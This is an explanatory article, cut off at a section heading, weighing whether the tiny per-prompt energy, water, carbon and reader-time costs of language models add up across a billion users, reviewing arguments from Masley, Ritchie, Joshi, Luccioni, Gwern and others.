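# Do the small harms of using language models add up? Energy, water and low-quality text at scale

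## How a tiny cost per use could become a large total

A large language model is a computer program trained on an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, use such a model to respond to questions and requests that people type in. Each exchange uses electricity and often water, which helps cool the building that houses the computers. If the user passes the answer on, somebody may also spend time reading it. The electricity, water and time are very small for one exchange, but more than a billion people now use such systems, many of them several times a day. People who have examined the figures disagree about whether the total is a serious problem or remains minor compared with everything else those users do.

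### Prompts, training and watt-hours

A prompt, also called a query or message, is one request that a user sends to a language model. To answer it, the trained model runs on specialised chips in a data centre, a building full of computers that serve customers over the internet. Engineers call this process inference. The model produces its answer one short word, or piece of a longer word, at a time. Each piece takes another round of calculation, so a long answer uses more energy than a short one. Nearly all of the electricity becomes heat. Many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water, and many of the power stations that supply them also use water.

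Training is the earlier stage, in which the developer repeatedly adjusts the model until it predicts its training text well. Most of the energy for training is used before the public sends any prompts, and the amount is the same whether a thousand people or a billion then use the model. Gilbert (2025), in *Is ChatGPT bad for the environment?*, a piece for the Bennett Institute for Public Policy at Cambridge, cites an estimate of 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Anyone estimating the energy used per prompt therefore has to choose between counting inference alone and adding a share of the training energy, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows.

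A watt is a rate of using energy, and a watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. A kilowatt-hour is a thousand watt-hours, and a terawatt-hour (TWh), the usual unit for whole countries and industries, is a trillion. Gilbert puts an hour of electric oven use at 4 kilowatt-hours, or 4,000 Wh. *A cheat sheet for why using ChatGPT is not bad* (Willison, 2025) records that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of about 0.34 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt in June 2025. By those figures, a prompt uses as much electricity as the oven does in just under a third of a second, and an hour of baking uses as much as nearly 12,000 prompts. The early claims that a prompt needs ten times the electricity of a Google search and that a conversation uses up a bottle of water are still widely repeated, but they are based on older and much higher estimates.

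### How many people, how many prompts

OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users. That figure included users of its programming tool Codex and its workplace product as well as ChatGPT, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). Two months later, Altman told the company's developer conference that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, according to Rocha's report from the event, *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas* (2026).

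Counts of prompts are scarcer, and the standard one is from mid-2025. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a digest of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI, gives about 2.5 billion messages a day, or 29,000 a second, from more than 700 million weekly users. That is three or four messages per weekly user per day. At the same rate, 1.2 billion users in late 2026 would send about 4.3 billion messages a day.

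The rate may well have gone up. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than when they joined. Indirect evidence comes from Adam Fry, who leads consumer products at OpenAI. He said in November 2026 that ChatGPT handles about a fifth as many "search-like queries" as Google handles queries (Schwartz, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, 2026). Google handles 5 trillion searches a year, or almost 14 billion a day, according to it-daily's *This is how many prompts users enter in ChatGPT every day*. A fifth of that is 2.8 billion a day, which is more than all ChatGPT messages in mid-2025, only some of which were searches. However, the Google figure is from 2025, and OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*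 notes.

These figures cover one company's chatbot, and Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers run others. The number of messages is also becoming a less reliable measure of the computing used, because of agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, repeatedly calling itself and other programs. One message asking an agent to repair a piece of software can set off hundreds of rounds of inference.

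### The argument in its simplest form

The worry about small costs rests on a multiplication:

total cost = cost of one use × number of uses

At the mid-2025 figures of 0.34 Wh per prompt and 2.5 billion prompts a day, the total is 850 million Wh a day, enough to keep nearly 9,000 electric ovens running day and night. Over a year, that is about 0.3 TWh. A total can be large even when each use adds too little for anyone to notice, if there are enough uses. Whether 0.3 TWh counts as large depends on what it is compared with, and the parties to the debate choose different comparisons.

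The two factors also affect each other. When something becomes cheaper or more efficient, people tend to use more of it, and the extra use offsets part or all of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Prices for language models can fall very fast. BNN Bloomberg reported that OpenAI cut the price of Luna, its low-cost model, by 80% at the end of July 2026. So less harm per prompt does not necessarily mean less harm in total, which also depends on how the number of prompts has changed.

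The same multiplication applies to time. Suppose one message in a thousand leads to a text that wastes two minutes of a reader's time. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that makes more than 80,000 wasted hours. The one in a thousand and the two minutes are invented to illustrate the calculation. The energy calculation at least starts from a figure the company has released, but estimating wasted time would require finding out how much careless text people pass on and how much of it anyone reads.

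The popular name for such text is "AI slop". "Slop" first meant mud, and later the kitchen scraps that farmers feed to pigs. By 2024 people online were using it for machine-made pictures and writing that nobody had asked for, and Simon Willison, the programmer whose note on energy appears above, helped spread the usage on his blog that May. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025. Calling something slop states a fact, that a model produced it, and makes a judgment, that it is worth little. People can agree on the fact but disagree on the judgment, so the more neutral term "low-quality output" is useful. It means machine-written material that someone passes on without enough care to make it worth the reader's time. It excludes a model's draft that the user has checked, cut and corrected.

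With both energy and slop, part of the harm falls on people other than the user. Economists call such harm an externality. Carbon dioxide from a gas-fired power station affects everyone, and the reader of the slop loses the two minutes. Users' bills also reflect little of this harm. Only about one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays for it, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). The rest pay nothing for either their first prompt of the month or their hundredth.

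### Sums, limits and feedback

Small contributions can combine in several ways, and multiplication is the easiest to handle. Electricity use is the standard example. Ten similar prompts use ten times the energy of one, regardless of who sends them or what other people are doing at the time. The total is therefore the average energy per prompt multiplied by the number of prompts. Each prompt adds only the energy it uses itself, even if a billion other people are also sending prompts.

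Things go differently where many people draw on a resource of limited capacity. Consider a volunteer who moderates a discussion forum and can read 50 posts carefully in an evening. If 30 arrive, a careless machine-written one costs her a minute or two. If 70 arrive, 20 go unread or she skims them all, and now each additional bad post pushes out a good one. The cheapness of machine writing matters here because it multiplies the posts without giving her any more evenings. A forum of this kind is a commons, a resource that many people share and any of them can degrade. So is a river basin, where a data centre may take water all through a wet spring without anybody downstream noticing and then take the same amount in a dry August, when farmers are already short. In such cases the harm is roughly

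harm = (total demand − capacity) × damage per unit of excess

when demand exceeds capacity, and close to nothing when it does not. An average over the whole world or the whole year can therefore look harmless while one place is in trouble. Equally, a frightening total may do no damage at all if it falls where there is room to spare.

Electricity itself can become a capacity problem, because it has to reach a particular place through particular cables. Gilbert describes how, in 2022, demand from new data centres along the M4 motorway led the Greater London Authority to warn housebuilders that three west London boroughs, Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow, would have no grid connections for new homes for 13 years. Chatbots were not the cause, since ChatGPT only appeared in November of that year. But the case shows that data centres can use up the capacity of a local grid and hold up new housing,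 even if their share of the world's electricity is small.

Small harms can also grow through feedback, where the effects of many uses change what happens next. Language models learn largely from text that developers collect from the web. Suppose a model attributes a well-known saying to the wrong person, and thousands of users paste the mistake into blog posts and homework answers. When a developer gathers text for the next model, the wrong attribution appears more often. The new model is then more likely to repeat it, and its users publish it again. The effect of each pasted mistake is not fixed in advance, since most will disappear but a few may lead to a thousand later copies. Whether the process grows or dies out depends on factors such as how carefully developers filter their training text and how much new human writing they add, which can't be determined by counting prompts.

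Evidence about one of these processes is therefore of little use for judging the others. A reliable figure for watt-hours per prompt is most of what is needed to calculate the plain sum, but it does little to help predict whether a moderator in her sixth hour of reading will give up, or what the next generation of models will learn from the output of this one.

### Is it large, is it bad, and should anyone stop?

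People arguing about this subject often switch between several questions, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from answering different ones. One question is whether the total is large. Answering it requires a measurement and some agreement on what to compare it with.

Another question is whether the total is bad on balance. Benefits can justify a large total harm. Hospitals use a great deal of electricity, and few people hold it against them. In the mid-2025 research that UNU summarises, about one ChatGPT message in ten involved tutoring, and any fair assessment would have to weigh what those students learned against the harm. It would also have to include what people would have done otherwise. Someone who gives up a prompt may spend half an hour looking for the same answer on a computer, which also uses electricity. The people who benefit may also not be the people who are harmed,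 in which case a net benefit is little comfort to those harmed.

A third question is whether any one user has a reason to hold back, and the answers to the other two don't settle it. A person can consistently believe that the total is large and that she has no reason to send fewer prompts, because her own share makes no detectable difference or because companies and governments make the decisions that matter. Gilbert comes close to this position. He sees little sense in discouraging citizens from using ChatGPT on environmental grounds and would rather they insulated their homes. But he doesn't think concern about the industry's energy and water use is overblown, and he wants companies to report what they use. Moral philosophers disagree about whether having a share too small to notice leaves a person free to do as she likes.

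A single use can also do noticeable harm when the total is small. An employee who sends a colleague four pages of chatbot text he hasn't read wastes that colleague's afternoon. He would have a reason not to do this even if nobody else used a chatbot.

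## The view that one person's use is trivial and stays trivial when summed

Willison's note on ChatGPT's energy use mostly recommended Andy Masley's *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*. Masley, who taught physics for seven years, took up the subject after people at parties told him that using ChatGPT was terrible for the planet. He thinks people can use it as much as they like without worrying about the climate. Hannah Ritchie, who researches energy and the environment at Oxford and Our World in Data, checked his assumptions and agreed. She admits in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* that she had felt a bit guilty about using AI herself, but she stopped worrying because of the numbers.

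### How Masley gets to 1/150,000

In *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad*, Masley estimates that an average prompt causes less than 1/150,000 of an average American's daily carbon emissions. He shows his calculations in *What's the full "hidden" climate cost of a ChatGPT prompt?*, which he wrote for readers who suspected him of leaving things out.

He starts from 0.3 Wh. That already covers the chips' work on the answer, the time they sit idle between prompts, the cooling and the other overheads of the building. Training takes about 40% of the energy that AI uses in the United States, so he treats the 0.3 Wh as the remaining 60% and arrives at 0.5 Wh. An average American power station emits 0.37 grams of carbon dioxide per watt-hour, and the electricity that data centres use is 48% more carbon-intensive than average:

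0.5 Wh × 0.37 g per Wh × 1.48 ≈ 0.27 g

Making the chips accounts for about 4% of their lifetime emissions, and including it brings the total to 0.28 g. Sending the answer over the internet adds a negligible amount.

Some of these inputs are rough. The 40% is an average for all American AI, not for ChatGPT alone. The 4% hardware share may be too low, since the French developer Mistral attributed 11% of its own model's emissions to hardware, in an analysis that Willison summarises. But using 11% only raises the result to 0.31 g.

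Masley calculates that a car emits 0.28 g in driving four feet, and that a laptop causes the same emissions in a minute. The 0.3 Wh of electricity would run a microwave for one second or a wireless router for three minutes. If ChatGPT's servers were in his home in Washington, 19,600 prompts would add a dollar to his electricity bill. He estimates that each prompt uses about 2 millilitres of water, most of it at power stations. The average American's daily water footprint of 1,600 litres would cover 800,000 prompts, and the water used to make one T-shirt would cover 1.3 million.

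Masley estimates that it takes about 1,000 prompts to raise an American's emissions for the day by 1%, though his figure of 1/150,000 of daily emissions per prompt implies 1,500. Reading 1,000 answers of 100 words each would take six and a half hours, which the user might otherwise have spent driving or shopping. *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?* (Bateman and Masley, 2026) later lowered the estimate to between 200 and 1,000 prompts.

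The conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figure per prompt. Ritchie first used the old estimate of 3 Wh and up to 3 g of carbon dioxide per prompt. Even at that rate, ten prompts a day for a year came to 11 kg, or 0.16% of an average Briton's emissions from energy and industry. After Google published a measurement of 0.24 Wh per prompt for its own chatbot, Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, cut her electricity estimate about tenfold but didn't change her advice.

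Comparisons with streaming are less reliable than comparisons with driving or heating, whose energy use is much better known. Willison equates a ChatGPT prompt with 5 to 10 seconds of Netflix, using a 2020 estimate of the energy that streaming takes. Bateman and Masley give 10 to 20 minutes, because Masley now believes streaming is far more efficient. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 60, although all three writers consider one person's use trivial.

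### From small numbers to better priorities

The climate responds to the total amount of carbon dioxide in the air, regardless of its source. Masley uses this to answer the complaint that a prompt uses ten times as much energy as a Google search. A digital clock draws a million times the power of an analog watch, yet nobody criticizes people for owning one. On this view, an activity should be judged by how much it adds to a person's total emissions and what that person gets in return.

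So a sensible person starts with the large sources of emissions she can do without. In *For the climate, little things don't add up*, Masley ranks political work for a cleaner grid first, well above any lifestyle change. Among lifestyle changes, he would start with green electricity, an electric car and fewer flights. Prompts come hundreds of lines further down his list. An average American's daily coffee-making or ironing causes more emissions than 100 prompts.

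He also thinks that worrying about prompts does harm, because people will change only so many habits and listen to only so many appeals. He cites surveys in which 23% of Americans said they had thought a lot about climate change and 65% said they rarely or never discuss it with friends. A warning about chatbots may therefore take up one of the few chances to get someone's attention. He compares three invented people. Freddy gives up a habit of 2,000 prompts a day for a year and saves 0.2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Bob goes vegan for a year and saves 0.4 tonnes. Kate spends the year on a committee of 500 that keeps a nuclear power station open for another decade, and her share of the saving is 70,000 tonnes. Willison adds that shaming people out of using ChatGPT on environmental grounds could be called "itself an unethical act".

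The step about attention has the least evidence behind it. The surveys show that attention is scarce, but not that someone who frets about prompts would otherwise have joined Kate's committee, and she might do both. Kate's 70,000 tonnes is also generous, because it credits the committee with everything the power station saves in ten years. But even if she deserved credit for only a thousandth of that, she would have saved as much as 350 Freddys, so the ranking holds even if the claim about distraction is wrong.

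### One person's prompts and AI as a whole

Masley separates two questions: how much ChatGPT adds to a user's own footprint, and how much it harms the planet as a whole. He thinks people confuse the two because data centres are so visible. He imagines all Americans teleporting their food to a single national microwave, which would use as much electricity every day as Seattle and get heavy news coverage. The country's microwaves already use that much, but they are scattered among millions of kitchens and nobody adds up the total. A data centre looks so harmful because it does small jobs for a great many people in one building.

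Chat also accounts for only a small share of the electricity used by AI-focused data centres. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, supposes that the world sends 10 billion text queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each, which would make up about 2% of what these data centres used in 2025. Companies don't publish what they use the rest for, but she suspects that much of it runs AI that people never ask for, such as search summaries, advertising and social media feeds.

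This is why Ritchie can tell people to stop worrying about their prompts and also say that AI's total energy demand is a problem. Willison likewise thinks that most individual prompts have very little impact but that "the overall costs still add up to something substantial". By June 2026 Masley wanted to drop the subject of prompts. In *A plug for a tool I made*, he points out that developers are planning data centres that would each use whole percentage points of American power, and he would rather people argued about those and about cleaning up the grid.

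### "But everyone does it"

One reader responded to Ritchie's article by comparing chatbot use to fast fashion. The reader wrote that one person's cheap clothes do little damage, but the effects add up because a great many people buy them, and that the same is true of chatbots.

Masley's reply is that everything else those people do adds up as well. Suppose a person's emissions are E, of which prompts cause a small part, a. For N such people the share is

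(N × a) / (N × E) = a / E

which is what it was for one. If prompts are a hundred-thousandth of each person's emissions, they are a hundred-thousandth of the group's. Persuading everyone to give them up would then do no more for the world's footprint, in proportion, than giving them up does for one's own. People differ, of course, but that does the argument little harm. The share for a mixed group is an average of its members' shares, weighted by how much each emits, so it can't be higher than the share of the heaviest user. By this reasoning fast fashion is a far better target than chatbots, given how much water a T-shirt takes.

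This is correct as a statement about shares, but Masley makes an arithmetic error when he checks it. He estimates that AI caused 0.07% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions in 2024 and that 100 prompts a day add 0.007% to an American's emissions. He explains the tenfold gap partly by the AI that people use without noticing. But 100 times 1/150,000 is 0.07%, not 0.007%. The corrected figure matches AI's share of world emissions only by coincidence, because few people send 100 prompts a day. An American who sends three or four, the average for ChatGPT's users in mid-2025, adds about 0.002%, which is about a thirtieth of AI's share of world emissions. So the ratio argument works for chat prompts, but a chat user's small share is a poor guide to AI's total emissions.

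A small share of a harmful total is also still harmful, since if emissions do damage, 0.07% of them do roughly 0.07% of it. And almost any activity looks small if it is divided into small enough units. Masley's list of things too minor to campaign about includes ten minutes of air conditioning and a minute of hot shower, although air conditioning and hot water use a lot of energy in many homes. Elsewhere he gives a better argument, calling an activity bad for the environment if everyone doing it would make it very hard to avoid the worst of climate change before the world switches to clean energy. Eating meat at every meal fails that test, while cycling and using chatbots pass. But this is a claim about the size of the total, and only measurements of the total can support it.

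New consumption is a harder case for him. A household that emits 10 tonnes a year and has to get down to 9 must cut 1 tonne. If it takes up a habit that emits 0.1 tonnes a year, it must cut 1.1 tonnes, which is 10% more, even though the habit adds only 1% to its footprint. The ratio doesn't show this because it compares the habit with the household's total emissions, not with the cut it needs to make.

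Masley argues that AI's emissions aren't special just because they are new. Every day's emissions are new, he says, and doubling the coal burned at an old plant does the same harm as opening a second one. That is true, but AI still adds emissions. His stronger reply is that prompts replace other activities. Someone who spends an evening reading a chatbot's answers isn't out driving, so her emissions may even fall. This argument depends on how much time she actually spends reading.

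### Agents, video and the neighbours

People who use agents may use far more energy than people who only chat. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, an August 2026 post on The Climate Brink, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather accepts the chat figures as "basically right" but found that they didn't describe his own use. Over eight weeks he typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and these set off more than 14,000 calls to the model. He estimates that each prompt used about 150 Wh, roughly 600 times the figure for chat, with an uncertainty of about a factor of two either way. The model's output made up only 0.4% of the text it processed, so his reading time did little to limit the energy used. A year at that rate would add about 2% of an average American's greenhouse gas emissions, and he calls it "a net new source of emissions".

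Defenders of chatbots mostly grant this. Ritchie estimates that someone who gives agents 24 tasks a day might use 2.4 kilowatt-hours, about 7% of the average American's electricity, which she describes as "not nothing". Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, agrees with her about people who chat but makes an exception of himself because he spends much of his workday running two or three agents at a time. Ritchie also says her reassurance might not apply to people who generate a lot of video, and in the first version of *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment* Masley said he would avoid AI video for environmental reasons.

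They also concede that location matters. Masley accepts that data centres strain local grids and that utilities in Georgia, Kansas and Virginia have delayed closing fossil-fuel plants or proposed new gas ones. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI ran gas turbines without the air permits it needed, which Willison called the biggest environmental scandal in AI at the time. Masley is inclined to believe the residents who complained about the air. He favours local regulation, because a boycott by users would hardly change what any one building emits. Location also weakens the T-shirt comparison, because the cotton may have grown on another continent, where its water use has no bearing on whether the river beside a data centre can supply enough.

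Ritchie and Masley weigh these harms against the benefits to users. Ritchie suggests that giving up a few searches a day could do net harm because people would lose those benefits. In his first version, Masley argued that even tiny emissions would be too much if language models had no use at all. He now argues that a useless prompt would be no worse than the decorative lights in his bedroom, and that people needn't justify either. He also cites an International Energy Agency scenario in which wide use of AI cuts emissions in 2035 by three times as much as data centres would emit even with very fast AI growth. Beyond Fossil Fuels (2026) disputes such claims and finds that most of them concern older, more specialised forms of AI, which use far less energy than chatbots. Masley himself thinks it would be "goofy" to credit a single prompt with such savings.

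Masley's argument covers only energy, water and carbon. When critics say that ChatGPT "just produces slop", he asks them to argue that separately from the climate. His ratio would be hard to apply to slop. It compares the carbon emissions from a user's prompts with those from everything else she does, but slop wastes other people's time, and one user can post a thousand pages in a day without reading any of them.

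## The view that the small costs do add up

People who think the small harms add up mostly accept that a single prompt uses little energy. Ketan Joshi, who writes about energy and climate and boycotts generative AI, doesn't think one query is a large part of anyone's daily energy use. He argues in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact* (2025) that a person's small share can't show whether the growth of a whole industry is good or bad for the climate. Others worry less about electricity than about forums, journals and software projects, now that anyone can produce a page of text in seconds.

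### New demand on a grid that has to get cleaner

Joshi calls chatbot use "completely new demand", or else a replacement for something far more efficient. He estimates that doing a sum with a chatbot takes several million times the energy of doing it on a calculator. A household that has to cut its emissions has more to cut if it takes up a new habit, and the same goes for a country's grid, where fossil-fuelled power stations supply whatever clean sources can't:

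fossil generation = total demand − clean generation

Suppose a country uses 100 TWh of electricity a year, of which 40 are clean, and builds enough wind and solar to add 5 TWh in a year. If demand stays flat, fossil generation falls from 60 TWh to 55. If new data centres use an extra 5 TWh, it stays at 60. The data centres use less than 5% of the country's electricity, but they cancel all of that year's cut in fossil generation. Joshi thinks something like this is happening in the United States, where new renewable power goes to data centres and old coal and gas plants keep running. In *Oh I'm using more energy*, Doug Belshaw, who co-wrote a paper on the subject for Friends of the Earth, says that data centres in Ireland absorbed all the growth in wind power between 2017 and 2023. Chatbots can't explain much of that, since ChatGPT existed for only the last year or so of the period.

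New electric cars would cancel the cut too, but they would also replace petrol. So the claim depends on how much of the growth in demand comes from data centres, and the two sides can interpret the same facts differently. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, reports that AI uses a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting does. But the power that data centres need has been doubling roughly every year.

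It also matters how much of that growth is chat. In *Should we worry about the environmental impact of our own use*, Innes (2026) multiplies ChatGPT's mid-2025 traffic by Google's lower figure for energy per prompt and gets 600 megawatt-hours a day. He writes that "negligible" describes one prompt, not a couple of billion people each sending a hundred or so a day, but that would be 80 times the traffic he starts from. His 600 megawatt-hours would supply about 21,000 American households, roughly the number in a small city. Text chat on that scale can't cancel a country's progress by itself, so the argument that small costs add up depends on heavier uses or much more growth.

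### Who the data centres are for

A second argument is that the use of AI leads technology companies to build more data centres. The University of Southampton's *Impacts of GenAI on the environment*, a guide for its staff and students, attributes the need for more data centres to individual use and the expectation that AI will always be available. Willison defends chatbot use, but his note on Ritchie's article mentions the "inevitable counter-argument" that users' combined demand drives this investment.

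Using language models could contribute to the industry's growth in two ways. Prompts fill up the servers, so the company buys more. Investors also look at how many people use a product before they pay for the next data center. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026, according to Ostrovsky, and somebody who asks one question a week adds as much to that count as somebody who asks hundreds. This is roughly why Joshi thinks a boycott is worthwhile. He sees it as a refusal to "juice the stats" of an industry he considers unethical, though he doesn't expect it to save much carbon dioxide.

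In *The hidden environmental costs of a single AI prompt*, an interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, Sasha Luccioni, a researcher who was then climate lead at the AI company Hugging Face, says she thinks users underestimate their power. If they all stopped using a product, she says, it "would make a big difference". Few people would dispute that, but the effect of one person stopping alone is much less clear.

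The argument is weakest where it assumes that data-centre construction closely follows use. Ritchie estimates that text queries make up about 2% of what AI-focused data centres consume, so much of the construction could have causes other than chat use. Joshi himself weakens the argument when he bets that a large part of text generation happens without clear human intent, because companies have built it into search engines and office software. If he is right, the usage figures partly reflect companies' decisions to add text generation to their products.

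### Whether a worse activity is an excuse

Belshaw calls Masley's comparisons "whataboutism", which means answering a complaint by pointing to something worse. A flight does far more damage than a prompt, but that doesn't make the prompt's damage smaller, and a person can cut down on both. Joshi adds that almost anything, including SUVs, can look acceptable as a share of a large enough total. When people tell him data centres are only a few percent of the total, he asks at what percentage they would start to worry. He says he has never had a clear answer.

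The charge applies only partly to Masley. He mostly argues about priorities, and a comparison with flights is what people need to decide where an hour of campaigning will save the most carbon. The comparison fails only when it is used to show that a pointless prompt is fine.

Luccioni prefers to compare a prompt with other ways of doing the same job. She and her colleagues found that asking a large generative model a question like "what's the capital of France" can take 20 to 30 times as much energy as using an older kind of model that extracts the answer from existing text. She compares this to driving to the local pharmacy when one could cycle. In *The true environmental cost of asking ChatGPT everything* (Pitcher, 2025), Shaolei Ren, an engineer at the University of California, Riverside, hopes that people who know how much energy and water AI uses and how it harms health will weigh this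 against the benefit, and that some will then stop using AI to plan their day. He also cautions that AI caused less than 1% of carbon emissions at the time. Masley's point about the digital clock applies here too, but it isn't a reason to choose the wasteful method when the other is just as quick.

### Grocery lists and the habits they start

Pitcher describes a video that Ejay Hernandez posted in January 2025, urging people to write their grocery lists with ChatGPT. It had almost ten million views. Five days later he withdrew the advice because he hadn't known about the environmental effects. If a tenth of those views had each led a different person to ask for a list every week, the lists would use about 18 megawatt-hours a year at 0.34 Wh each, which is less than two American households use.

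So the argument from habit must be about what small requests, such as grocery lists, lead to. Luccioni told Pitcher that young people have got used to ChatGPT as a "constant companion", and she worries that people who take the train to protect the climate have developed no similar habits for AI. Because ChatGPT is free, they don't see the resources it uses. The danger is that someone who learns to take every small question to a chatbot will later use AI just as readily for video, long "reasoning" and agents, which all use much more energy.

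In a draft paper, *The Electricity Cost of Everyday AI*, Zhang and Long (2026) explain how small harms might add up. The same text box accepts a spelling question and a job for an agent, and a subscription makes the next prompt feel free. Choosing the strongest model therefore costs the user nothing extra and protects against a bad answer. Zhang and Long sorted 10,000 public conversations by the least powerful tool that would have been enough. Something like a search engine or a calculator would have been enough for 6.4%, and a small language model for another 35.4%. Using the least powerful adequate tool each time would save about 10% of the energy compared with using a standard top model for everything, and 76% compared with using a reasoning model, which works through many intermediate steps before it answers. These figures imply that replacing a standard top model with a reasoning model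 as the default would nearly quadruple the energy used for the same questions. The labels are a first pass that people still need to check, so the percentages are rough.

This evidence doesn't show that using low-energy prompts leads people to use energy-intensive ones. Couch runs agents for much of his workday, and he might well do that even if he had never asked a chatbot for a recipe. If companies make an energy-intensive mode the default, users' habits aren't the main cause of the higher energy use. Testing the claim would require following the same users over a few years.

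### What a careless comment costs a forum

The best-known statement of the worry about text comes from the essayist Gwern Branwen. In *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, he suggests that the discussion forum LessWrong require people to improve machine-written text before posting it, which includes checking that its references exist and support what it says. They could post raw output if they openly presented it as a sample. He writes that anything else "pollutes the commons".

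He sees a comment as a gift from both its author and its readers, who give it their time on the assumption that the author tried to make it worthwhile. He therefore argues that the author should never put in much less effort than the readers will. If someone takes ten seconds to paste in a chatbot's answer and 200 people spend a minute each on it, the readers lose more than three hours in total and gain nothing they couldn't have got by asking the chatbot themselves.

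One empty comment does a forum little harm, because readers can skim it and move on. Even good contributions can do damage in large numbers. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) gives the example of the security mailing list of Linux, the free operating system. Different people ran the same AI tools on the Linux code and reported the same bugs, until Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called the list "almost entirely unmanageable". The first report of a bug helps the project, but later, identical reports only take up maintainers' time.

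Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, after Garrett Hardin's 1968 example of herders on a shared pasture. Each herder gains the full value of an extra cow, but they all share the damage from overgrazing, so they keep adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Here the shared resource is the time of people who can check other people's work.

### Why careful writers lose readers too

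The damage would be limited if readers could spot careless text before reading it, but they have lost some of the signs that used to help. Kostakos (2026) points out in *Ignore the Writing* that length and polish in an academic paper once suggested months of effort, and now anybody can produce both on demand.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, works out what readers might do about it. In his model a reader can ignore a paper, check it or trust it unchecked. Let p be the probability that its author is right, V the value of using a correct result, D the damage from using a wrong one and c the cost of checking. The reader's payoffs are

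ignore: 0

check: pV − c

trust: pV − (1 − p)D

Checking is the best choice when p, the author's chance of being right, lies between c/V and 1 − c/D. With V = 1, D = 2 and c = 0.2, readers check authors whose chance of being right is between 20% and 90%. When papers take less work to write, readers have more of them to check in the same number of hours, so c rises. At c = 0.5, readers check only authors between 50% and 75%. At c = 2/3, they check no one, believing every author above two-thirds and ignoring every author below.

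No single paper raises c noticeably, but together they change who gets read. A newcomer with a 40% chance of being right loses the readers she had at the start, although her work is no worse. Readers stop checking the work of an established author with an 80% chance of being right. The model therefore predicts that unknown writers lose trust while well-known ones get more than they should, which differs somewhat from the common argument that readers come to trust everything less. Kuhle also shows that these effects reverse if AI reduces the work of checking faster than the work of writing.

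Some evidence from hiring fits the model. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied an online job platform that gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. After the tool was introduced, the correlation between how well a letter fitted the job and whether the employer responded fell by 52%, and employers relied more on work histories. The correlation fell more among experienced employers. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) simulated a market in which employers can learn nothing about ability from written applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

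Elsewhere readers seem less suspicious. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, cites six experiments in which people could tell AI-written self-descriptions from human ones only 50 to 52% of the time, and others in which trust fell when people believed they were seeing a mixture of the two. But only 4.4% of the 863 critical Amazon reviews in his own sample mentioned a suspicion that a machine had written the book. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of AI. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with British adults, found that labels made a text seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. The evidence for a loss of trust is strongest among experienced readers with something to lose. Readers who suspect nothing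 may instead be misled, which is a different harm from losing trust.

A shared project can also decline because its volunteers become discouraged. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) compares the large number of poor submissions to an attack that disables a website by sending it too many requests. It describes the effect on volunteers' enthusiasm as dire, though it acknowledges that AI also produces valuable contributions. When volunteers leave, those who remain have more to check.

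"Pollution" doesn't describe all machine-made material, though. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ask why slop keeps spreading if it is worth so little, and argue that it meets real demand and can have aesthetic value. Someone who sends friends a silly generated story they enjoy isn't polluting anything. Branwen's rule allows this, since he objects to output that people pass off as their own contribution.

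### Priced electricity and unpriced attention

Users on a free plan never see an electricity bill, but the data centre's operator does, and so has a reason to save energy. The price of electricity leaves out much of the harm from carbon, but a government can tax carbon, and anyone can compare the emissions from a prompt with those from a car. When someone posts careless text, the time lost is other people's. Those readers have no way to charge the poster for it, and a cleaner grid won't reduce the time they lose.

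By a rough calculation, wasted reading time could cost far more than the carbon from prompts. If a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $100 and an hour of reading is worth $15, both figures chosen only for illustration, Masley's 0.28 g per prompt costs about 0.003 cents. Two wasted minutes cost 50 cents, about 18,000 times as much. Even if only one prompt in a thousand wasted two minutes, the lost time would cost about 18 times as much as the carbon from all thousand prompts.

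Measurements can test most of these claims. The additivity argument would be much weaker if chat were a trivial part of the growth in electricity demand, and so would the demand argument if companies kept building at the same pace while people used chatbots less. For text, the open questions are how much careless writing people encounter and whether they respond by ignoring strangers. But measurements can't settle whether a more harmful activity excuses a less harmful one, or how much effort writers owe their readers.

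## The view that companies and governments, not users, are where to look

William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, agrees with AI's critics that something is ethically wrong. But in *Against Vibes Part 2* (2026), he argues that sending a prompt is usually not part of that wrong, and that people should direct their objections at the companies that build and sell language models. Others start from less radical premises and reach a similar conclusion, mostly because companies and governments decide where data centres go and what powers them.

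### Careless users and a powerful industry

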